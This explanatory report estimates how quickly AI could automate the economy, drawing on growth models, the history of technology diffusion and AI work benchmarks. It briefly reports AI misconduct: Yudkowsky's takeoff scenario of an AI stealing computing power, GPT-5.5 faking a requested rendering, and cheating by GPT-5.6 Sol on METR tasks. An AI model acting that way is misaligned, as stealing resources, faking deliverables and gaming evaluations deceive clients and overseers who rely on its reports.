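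Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow chip factories by building more of them. This answers the long-run objection better than the short-run one. Binder also acknowledges that the analysis doesn't examine chips during the transition in detail, and that the model could miss a shortage within a broader industry.

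The severity of the shortage would depend largely on how much computing each robot needs. At Binder's central estimate, a server with eight chips could run about 30 robots around the clock, so 10 million robots would need about 2.7 million chips. Patel says Nvidia ships millions of its recent chips each year, so the robots would take a large but manageable share. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, they would need 27 million chips, and the shortage could hold back robots for years. Replacing office workers and doing AI research would both add to demand for the same chips.

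### A planner, buyers and averages

Binder's transition model, like *GATE*, has a planner who knows every industry's needs and never builds the wrong factory. Real companies would misjudge demand, and some would wait to see whether the boom lasted.

Binder expects high profits to achieve much of what the planner would. Investors would bid up the prices of machinery and construction, which would draw in capital and bring idle factories back into use. The result also doesn't depend much on what the planner ultimately wants. Whether the goal is more electricity or more shoes, the best long-term plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final product at the end. Neither argument shows that companies acting separately would come close to the planner's pace. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder,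 on a discussion forum similarly objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

A second objection is that nobody would buy so much output. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so the first three doublings would have an obvious use if people could afford the goods. Binder also expects competition to keep owners reinvesting, and it would put similar pressure on countries, a point raised in Moorhouse's interview. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. That would give military rivals a strong motive to reinvest, though weapons, unlike machine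 tools, do not help to make more equipment.

The broad industry averages are a more technical problem, because an average for machinery doesn't show whether the economy can make enough reducers or EUV machines. Binder represents robot manufacturing as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, so a shortage of one special gear cannot appear in the results. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, although US chip factories depend on machines imported from ASML.

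Using finer categories does not necessarily lower the estimate. For the United States, the free-labour growth rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. But even in the larger model, the figures for how much equipment each industry needs come from only about 70 broad groups. Both growth rates also describe an economy that has already had time to expand every part of its supply chain, so they do not rule out a shortage of one essential part during the first doubling.

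## Engineering arguments that superintelligence could cut years to months

With today's production methods, a fully automated economy might double about once a year after a slower start. Superintelligence could improve those methods, and some researchers think it would compress the whole change into months. But "months" can refer to three different claims:

- Superintelligence arrives within months of human-level AI.
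- An automated economy doubles its output every few months.
- The whole economy switches from human labour to machines within months.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Alexander assert that superintelligence will arrive quickly. In their scenario, AI does most of a leading company's research by mid-2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year. Binder and the economist Robin Hanson calculate that economic output could double in months, but only in an economy that machines already run. Forethought expects even faster doubling eventually.

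Hardly anyone who offers engineering estimates claims that machines could take over the whole economy in months. The closest is the "hard takeoff" scenario in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In it, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power, until it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Shortly afterwards it has its own nanotechnology. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration and warns that such stories bring in many extra assumptions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but molecular factories did not follow, so much of the difficulty must lie in the later steps.

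Other fast estimates are closer to a year or two. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She said it might then take another year or two before AI and robots could do all the work of making more chips and robots.

Benjamin Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could be making a billion robots a year within five years, once robots are good enough. In a comment on the article, Kokotajlo guesses that superintelligence would cut this to about one year. Output would then have to double every three weeks from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025. Kokotajlo starts from the growth of aircraft production in the Second World War, roughly tenfold in the first year or two, and guesses how much faster robot production would grow with superintelligence.

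### Hanson's early model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 1998, calculated what would happen to growth if computers could replace workers as well as help them. Once they do, the growth rate is

growth = (c + s × p) ÷ (1 − b − s)

where c is general technical progress, p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, s is the share of output earned by computers and b is the share earned by other capital. Hanson sets c at 1% a year and b at 0.5, and assumes that computers halve in price every two years, which makes p about 35%. When machines take over human jobs, s rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth jumps from 4.3% a year to (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ 0.23, or about 45%, and output doubles every 18 months.

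Raising all the shares by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If people keep jobs worth 5% of output, it lengthens to 27 months.

All the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If p were zero, growth would be 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before machines took over. Hanson also assumes that machine workers fall in price as fast as computers, so any robot bodies they need would have to halve in cost every two years too. The model also treats new capital as available instantly, so it cannot be used to estimate how long the transition would take.

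In a version of the model where technology improves with production experience, cutting labour's share from 25% to 24.1% shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, there is no steady growth rate. The model is too sensitive to this share to be a good guide to dates. Hanson separately used the history of world growth to project when the economy would shift to doubling every year or two. His median date was around 2025, and the shift has not happened.

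### From directed workers to microscopic machines

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with factories and divides the acceleration into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how this might work, with people wearing cameras and earpieces while AI tells them what to do. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can.

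A tenfold rise looks ambitious on a rough calculation. About 62% of American workers have cognitive jobs. If they all moved to physical work, the physical workforce would be 2.6 times as large. Binder cites data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. Bringing every workplace up to that level would raise the total gain to about fourfold. The remaining factor of 2.5 would have to come from longer operating hours, better designs and more machines, and the new workers would need machines too.

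In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to how many units manufacturers have made, to estimate how much this copying would speed up. Todd reports that the cost of solar energy has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production, and that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40%. If a robot takes 20% less work to make, the existing robots can copy themselves in 20% less time.

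The effect compounds. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each doubling shortens the next by a fixed percentage.

| Reduction per doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold growth) | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 12 months |
| 5% | 8 years | 7 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 2 days |

Even at 20%, the doubling time takes about three years to fall below six months. Most of that time goes into the first few doublings, when the robots have little experience.

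Learning curves measure cost, however, and much of the historical fall in costs came from saving labour. Saving labour would help little in an economy where it is already cheap. Binder calculated how fast the American economy could have copied itself at various dates if labour had been free, and found that the rate more than halved between 1947 and 2017. Over that period, manufacturers learned to use fewer workers and more machinery. Engineers trying to make factories copy themselves quickly would learn different things, but no industry has a record of how fast they would improve.

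The third stage is what Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the fastest rate at which machines could copy themselves. A population of fruit flies can double in days, so they think artificial machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

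Smaller machines can work faster because their parts travel shorter distances and their tools cut less material. One commenter on Todd's article estimates that most manufacturing processes run four times as fast when everything is a quarter of the size, and that a self-copying machine shop on that scale could double every five weeks. Heating and some other processes don't speed up this way. Even with a five-week doubling time, growing from one robot to a billion would take almost three years.

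Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up large structures. Biology therefore proves that fast copying is possible, but not that anything able to run an industrial economy could copy itself as quickly.

### Older recipes and short-lived machines

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates doubling times of four to eight months using methods that exist now or existed in the past. Binder starts with factories that run day and night and take no longer to build than the fastest current projects, then changes their production methods.

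| Production methods | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Average methods of 2017 | 12 months |
| No offices, driver's cabs or services that exist only for workers | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, cheaper short-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods | about 6 months |
| The best methods from 1947 to 2017, with better management, short-lived equipment and nothing built for workers | 4.5 to 5 months |

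Durable equipment makes sense when the economy grows slowly. But an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's later years hardly matter. It would be better to build a cheaper one that wears out sooner.

Older production methods help for a similar reason. A steel mill in 1947 might have needed fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it used less machinery per ton of steel. When robots make labour cheap, the old mill is the better investment. Of 398 industries, Binder found 97 whose products were similar enough to compare across the decades, and used the model to select the best method for each.

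Factories actually used the old methods, which makes that part of the estimate stronger than others. Anthropic's Claude supplied the figures for how much lighter engineers could make each kind of equipment, and no test data supports them. Using only the most reliable comparisons of old methods, and removing whatever exists only for workers, gives a doubling time of about seven months.

If people consumed half of output, four to eight months would become roughly eight to sixteen.

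### Solar power and the limits of physics

Energy would be the tightest constraint on an economy that gave up fossil fuels. Binder calculates that with today's solar equipment, the electricity industry would need about 1.6 years to produce the electricity required to copy itself, even if plants ran day and night. This would limit how fast any economy that depended on this equipment could grow.

In the fourth part of the series, Binder therefore considers how light a solar power system could be. His design lasts one year instead of 25. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two light-absorbing layers each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made largely from iron ore store power for the night, and a transmission line carries the power 1,000 kilometres. In about ten days, such a system could generate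 as much energy as it took to make. Adding the energy needed to build the factories, and construction time, gives a doubling time of about 16 days.

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. If manufacturers could make every material with the theoretical minimum of energy, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about three days instead of ten. Superintelligence would gain much more by using less material than by making the same material more efficiently.

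The 16-day figure applies only to energy. In Binder's model of current industry, making energy completely free would shorten the doubling time of the whole economy only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then hold back growth. Binder thinks robots and chips could be tighter constraints than raw materials because their supply chains are long, but finds them much harder to analyse from first principles.

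Growth at this speed also couldn't last long on Earth. Binder estimates that covering all land with these panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Reaching that level would take between eight and nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the panels use, would run out well before then unless engineers found substitutes or new sources.

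### Whether intelligence can replace time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the argument for a very fast transition into two claims. The first is that automated research will make AI far better than human experts, which Epoch considers quite plausible. The second is that enough such AI could build technologies like nanotechnology within a couple of years. Epoch complains that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify the number of AI workers and their thinking speed, and estimate how long they would need to build it. Binder's solar system is the only public example of this approach that Epoch could think of.

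Epoch defends such calculations by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. The first rocket to do so flew 41 years later. Superintelligence would presumably have shortened that gap, but even though the calculation was correct, engineers still had a great deal of building and testing to do.

Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu makes a broader objection in the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Besiroglu argues that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power grew enormously, but other changes may have mattered just as much.

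Faster thinking may not speed up progress equally, partly because experiments take time. Suppose a new technology takes ten years to develop, with six years spent on design and administration and four on experiments that must be run one after another. If AI did the design and administration instantly, development would still take four years. To finish in six months, AI would also have to manage with an eighth as many successive experiments, or run each one eight times as fast. Better simulations and well-chosen tests could achieve some of this, and AI could run many experiments in parallel.

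In Binder's own design, for example, the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have demonstrated the material only for hundreds of hours. AI could test thousands of variants at once, but confirming that one lasts a year would take a year unless a quicker ageing test proved reliable. Companies in a fast-growing economy could build the batteries before the test finished and accept some failures, since they would replace the batteries soon anyway.

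Much practical knowledge also exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could recover the rest by trial and error. That is plausible, but each trial in a chip factory means waiting months for a batch of wafers.

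Existing factories would also have to make the first generation of new tools. Binder thinks factory employment might rise during that time. Someone suggested to Todd that making a billion robots a year would take about ten times the world's current lithium production. A participant in a discussion of Forethought's paper argues that raw materials won't limit fast growth, because the extra labour and capital that drive it can also extract more resources. This is a good argument about the long run, but new mines would have to open before their lithium could be used in batteries.

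Repairs could slow the first generation of robots further. Another commenter on Todd's article points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American driver. Robots working around the clock would put similar strain on their motors and joints. Lee considers repair one of the main obstacles and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with human-like abilities to producing hundreds of millions of affordable, durable ones.

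Cotra and Lee disagree most clearly about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain and expand its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots if all humans died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20. Lee argues that physical technologies have repeatedly spread more slowly than their early prototypes suggested. Delivery robots, for instance, worked well on a university campus six years ago but are still far from common. Cotra argues that robots mainly lack good software, which is improving quickly, and that superintelligence might use tiny, partly biological machines instead of humanoid robots.

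### Adding up a favourable case

The fast estimates combine into a rough timeline that starts when AI reaches human level at cognitive work. For the first doubling of output, the favourable column uses Binder's four-month doubling time and today's American investment rate of 13% of GDP. It also assumes that the automated sector starts with the right mix of equipment, so the doubling takes (1/2) × ln(1 + 1/0.13), or 1.1 years. The slower column uses the four years that Binder's more detailed model gives for doubling energy output with 2017 methods.

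| Step | Favourable | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence (Kokotajlo and Alexander) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Superintelligence to robots that can run the supply chain (Cotra) | 12 months | 24 months |
| First doubling of physical output (Binder) | 13 months | 48 months |
| Total | about 2.5 years | 6.5 years |

These steps would overlap. If companies built factories while engineers were still improving the robots, the total in the favourable case could fall to just over a year and a half. Investing half of GDP instead of 13% would shorten the first doubling to about seven months. After that, output could grow eightfold each year for as long as materials, energy and reinvestment allowed.

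An economy could double its output without being fully automated, because people might still be running the old half. But robots could take over in existing plants, which would need far less equipment than building new ones. The United States has about 60 million workers in physical occupations. If robots could do all of these jobs, and each did the work of four people, 15 million could replace them. Making that many would take 18 months at 10 million a year, the upper end of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030. At Kokotajlo's billion a year, it would take less than a week, but reaching that rate would first take a year.

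Even the shortest of these estimates therefore put full automation well over a year after human-level AI, without counting delays from hesitant customers, regulators or owners. Automation within months would have to bypass existing factories, for example with Yudkowsky's molecular machines. Epoch AI knows of no public estimate of how long AI would need to develop them.

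## The historical record of how technologies spread

Customers, managers and regulators took decades to accept most earlier technologies, and these delays are the main evidence for gradual automation. The evidence comes from case studies, such as those of factory electricity and the telephone exchange, and from statistics covering dozens of inventions.

### Electric power in factories

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of that decade (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only in the 1920s.

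Part of the delay came from the technology itself. Engineers did not have all the main components of a general supply system until about 1903, and the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. It fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

Factory owners also had to reorganize their factories. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Early electric factories often kept the shafts and belts and used one motor to drive a whole group of machines, so materials still moved through the building as before. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the factory floor around the work. David found that the switch to unit drive was strongly associated with a surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919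 and 1929.

David used the history of electrification to argue that it was too early, around 1990, to be disappointed in the computer. He also warned against using that history to forecast the spread of another technology, because its path depends on private decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet.

### Replacing the telephone operator

Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

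*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took nearly 90 years. AT&T had money and expertise, and it made its own equipment. It also had a strong motive to automate, because operators were more than half its workforce and their work grew faster than the number of customers. A network of 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections.

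For the first three decades, automatic telephone switches were not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no significant savings and no better service, although some small independent companies used Strowger's system in rural places where they could not staff a switchboard all night. Automatic switching did not match human operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917. AT&T then recommended it for large cities and expected it to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%.

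By then AT&T had built almost everything else around the telephone operator. Operators helped callers who did not know the number, timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a numbered dial until someone printed letters beside the digits. To introduce dialing, AT&T also needed new handsets, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings. It had to teach the public to dial, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

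Feigenbaum and Gross model the problem by assuming that tasks work better together if they are all manual or all automatic. When the benefit of matching is large enough, automating the central task alone loses money, however cheap the machine is. Automating everything at once can still be profitable if it saves enough to cover the cost. For AI, this favours the fast scenario, because a system able to do all the connected jobs in a firm would avoid the mismatch that delayed single-purpose machines.

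AT&T automated small telephone exchanges last because the savings there were low. Dial equipment mainly solved the problem of complexity in big cities, so elsewhere AT&T waited until the equipment improved or the town grew. Each exchange changed quickly. Most smaller cities switched to dial in a single event, and the number of operators there fell by nearly half.

### Adoption lags across countries

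Single cases may be unusual, so economists have also measured many technologies at once. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated when each country adopted a technology from how its use later grew, since growth is steep soon after adoption and then flattens. The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the average is 45.

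The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has become much shorter. On average, when one technology was invented ten years after another, its lag was 4.3 years shorter. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

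| Technology | Invented | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

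Technologies that could use existing infrastructure had the shortest lags. A 4G network, for example, upgrades a mobile network that already has masts and customers, and the figure counts people who live within its range, not people who use it. Solar panels and electric cars are also recent, but they needed new factories and had to compete with equipment that people already owned. AI software resembles the first group, while robots are more like tractors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that people have taken up AI software faster than they took up the personal computer.

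These averages are a poor estimate of how long automation would take after AGI. They are measured from invention, when most technologies are still expensive and unreliable. The 56 years for solar power were largely spent waiting for panels to become cheap, whereas AGI by definition already does the work at a competitive cost. The averages also include many poor countries, and Fink and colleagues find that rich ones typically adopt 20 to 80 years before the global average. Both points suggest a shorter delay in the countries likely to automate first.

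Other features of the data make technologies appear to spread faster than they do. The lag ends when a country starts using a technology, which can be long before most of its firms do. The researchers also chose technologies that eventually spread widely, so the averages leave out inventions that never caught on.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. In the 2026 data, developing countries use a typical technology about half as intensively as rich countries, though they have overtaken them in 4G. The world economy could therefore become fully automated long after the first country does.

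### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay arguing that AI will follow this historical pattern. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Such technologies can transform an economy, but only as fast as people and organisations adapt.

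Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, or application, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In his presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start using a product, and adaptation, when people change what they do because of it. When factories switched to electricity, early adoption meant attaching electric motors to the old shafts, and adaptation meant changing the floor plan.

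Earlier stages also depend on later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that, on this view, inventors can make progress only with feedback from people using earlier versions. If so, a company could not develop superintelligence in isolation and then release it, the way one does in the scenario *AI 2027*. The argument is more convincing for nursing or construction than for programming and AI research, where AI companies use their own products and get feedback every day.

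Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay. They argued that a new capability affects the economy only after people build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. They noted that Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts this part of their case because economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5% and employment is rising even in some jobs that looked vulnerable. They added that slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminal misuse, because a criminal can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

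The statistics that persuaded Thompson are weak evidence about what would follow AGI. Existing systems can't do every job, so growth should be fairly ordinary at this stage whether later automation is fast or slow. The historical argument is stronger, but it assumes that people will continue to do most of the work of adopting new technologies.

### Cases where change was fast

Some technologies spread in a few years. Iowa's farmers planted hybrid seed on less than a tenth of their corn land in 1935 and more than nine-tenths in 1939. Farmers could sow it with the equipment and methods they already had. Feigenbaum and Gross give the same explanation for the rapid spread of vaccines and antibiotics, which required no major changes in medical practice.

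Converting American car plants to war production in the Second World War is a more demanding test, because it required new machinery and retrained workers. The industry made more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped civilian production in February 1942, and the car companies turned to tanks, aircraft engines and bombers. Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. The plant completed its first whole aircraft in the autumn of 1942 and made 428 in its best month of 1944.

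US output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. It doubled every year on average, with human workers and 1940s technology.

The government made this possible by removing most of the usual reasons to wait. It guaranteed to buy the output, paid for many of the factories, and decided who got scarce steel and machine tools. Manufacturers already had proven designs and thousands of engineers who understood mass production, and they could hire from millions of unemployed people.

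Even so, Willow Run took about three years to go from an empty site to full output, and the doubling applied to one group of products that took resources from others. The whole American economy grew by roughly three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, a pace that would double it in a little under five years. The war shows how much of the normal delay comes from caution, competing priorities and uncertain demand, and gives an idea of how much delay remains when a government removes them.

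### Cunningham's diffusion calculation

Slow adoption might matter little if AI raised the economy's potential output fast enough. In a 2026 draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers that can do anything a person can, including physical work through robots. Their number doubles every year, and soon potential output does too. Cunningham then assumes, as a concession to sceptics, that adoption has a half-life of 20 years. If potential output stayed constant, the gap between actual and potential output would halve every 20 years, with about 3.5% of the remaining gap closing each year.

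With P for potential output and Y for actual output, this is

dY/dt = 0.035 × (P − Y)

If potential output (P) doubles every year, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.693. Actual output (Y) eventually grows at the same rate, so 0.693 × Y = 0.035 × (P − Y), which gives Y = P ÷ 21. Output that doubles every year takes 4.4 years to grow 21-fold, so the actual economy ends up about 4.4 years behind its potential.

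| Years after the start | Potential output | Actual output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 7 | 128 | 6.8 | 79% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 97% |

The delay is short because people close a fixed share of the gap between the economy and its potential, and that gap keeps widening. With ordinary growth of 3% a year, the same rule would leave the economy 21 years behind its potential. If the rule describes adoption correctly, a long lag in the historical data is compatible with a short one after AGI.

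The history gives the rule some support. AT&T's progress from nothing in 1919 to 32% in 1930 implies a half-life of about 20 years, and reaching 60% by 1940 implies one of about 16. Electrification fits badly at first, since a 20-year half-life starting in 1881 would have electrified 46% of factory power by 1899, when the true figure was 5%. It fits reasonably well from about 1903, when general supply systems were ready. A fixed 20-year delay would instead prevent any adoption until it ended, however large the potential gains. Cunningham argues that large gains would weaken resistance, since regulations would have to hold output ever further below its potential while the rewards for evading them grew.

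The weaker assumption is that potential output doubles every year. Cunningham uses a standard formula in which labour earns two-thirds of income and capital one-third. Under this formula, doubling the labour supply while capital stays fixed raises output by 59% (the draft's figure is a third). For output to double every year without better technology, capital must double every year too. Cunningham expects it to, because higher output pays for more investment.

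Much of the argument depends on that expectation. In the growth formula for a fully automated economy, with an investment share of 20% and depreciation of 5%, output can double in a year only if each unit of output needs about a ninth of the capital it needs now. If the economy invested half its output, each unit could still need only about a quarter of the capital it needs now. Better methods might reduce capital needs that much, and Cunningham expects AI researchers to make technical progress much faster. But Binder's production data imply a doubling time of 1.2 years even if the economy reinvests everything, and the first doubling would take longer.

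Closing 3.5% of the gap also becomes a different kind of task as the gap grows. For AT&T, a similar pace meant converting about 3% of its telephones a year. In the tenth year of the table, it means adding 24 times today's output in a single year. Potential physical output can double only if somebody builds the automated plants, and the two camps disagree about whether anyone could build them that fast. The calculation shows that slow adoption alone would not prevent explosive growth, but it assumes that construction can keep up.

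### A technology that can help to install itself

Earlier technologies helped somewhat with their own spread. Railways carried rails to the next stretch of track, and engineers use computers to design better computers. But people had to redraw factory floor plans for electric motors and work out new numbering systems for telephone switches, because the machines could not do it. The historical lags partly reflect how long that work took.

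We can therefore learn from history which jobs must be done before a working machine comes into general use, but not how long they would take if AI did many of them. In the AT&T case, the 28 years before the switch was good enough were mostly research, which superintelligence might shorten a great deal. Writing protocols, retraining managers and redesigning the accounts were office work, and AI could probably do most of it in weeks. Rewiring thousands of exchanges would need robots or a large human workforce.

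Small towns waited for cheaper telephone equipment. The length of a similar delay with AI would depend on how fast AI reduced the cost of making and installing the equipment. Regulators also had to approve new prices, and customers had to accept dialling their own calls. More intelligence could produce better applications for regulators and clearer instructions for customers, but they would still decide when to accept the change.

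## Tests of how much paid work AI can do

AI can help to install itself only if it can do the necessary work well enough for an employer to pay for it. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to whether it can. AI matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, soon after the test came out, yet its effect on the economy stayed small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this gap to the need for quick, automatic marking, which favours tidy tasks with clear answers. Some researchers have therefore given AI whole pieces of work that people had already done for pay.

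### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects, mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The judges don't use a checklist because, in early trials, some work met every item on one but still fell below professional standards.

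In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported success rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, also improved the test conditions by giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

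Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Poor quality was also common, affecting 46%. Fable 5's failures were less obvious. Its design for an engagement ring looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional jeweller.

Some failures are hard to notice without specialist software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. It produced a malformed model and faked the picture with an image generator. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI as the judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Human judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare it with the professional's version, which a paying client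 would not have.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR calculates time horizons, which Tadepalli used to estimate AI's research ability, by fitting a curve to each model's results. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an 80% horizon and the better-known 50% one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for recent models.

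| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For Mythos Preview, b is about 0.8 on these figures. The same curve then gives 95% success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, so the last figure is only a rough illustration. An employer who needed near-certainty could give this model only a few minutes' work at once, compared with two days' work if failure half the time were acceptable.

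Employers could get more from an AI model by learning which tasks suit it. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

The longest horizons are the least certain. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR also could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

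In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's measurements that included longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is probably between four and ten hours, because for other recent models it has been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

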